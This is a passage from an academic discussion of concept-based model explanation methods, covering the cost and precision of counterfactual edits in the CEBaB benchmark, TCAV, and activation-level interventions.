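The definition of the concept effect assumes that someone can change one concept and leave the others alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when concepts exclude each other. It also fails when editing tools are imprecise. In Rahman and colleagues' generated skin pictures, the control for pigmentation changed another structure more than it changed pigmentation. Human writers are better at this but not exact. The edits in *CEBaB* range from changing a few words to rewriting most of a review. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and people's ratings of the two versions mostly differed by at most one star. A one-star difference still matters, because changing the noise level from bad to good has an average effect of 0.72 stars.

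The 12,790 edits in *CEBaB* cost about $3,200 at 25 cents each, not counting the cost of checking them, and they cover four concepts in one kind of text. That price is moderate for a benchmark but high for a routine check. TCAV, by comparison, needs a few dozen example pictures per concept.

Interventions on activations take as little compute as TCAV, because they use the same vectors and only rerun part of the network. However, the new activation may not correspond to any possible input. *CEBaB* and Gat et al. both warn that changing a model's internal state can produce implausible states unless researchers control the changes carefully. A person can notice that an edited text is odd by reading it, but nobody can check a list of 100,000 numbers that way.

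With either kind of intervention, changing one concept at a time also fails when concepts can replace each other, as the cab's caption and picture can. The analyst has to remove them separately and together, and each added concept doubles the number of combinations.

Some concepts are easy to edit exactly. Software can change the contrast of a tissue image, recolour a bar or paste a hospital tag onto an X-ray, and these are often the irrelevant signals that an analyst most wants to rule out. A few dozen pairs of original and edited images are enough to check whether a concept score has the right sign and whether the effect is large enough to matter.
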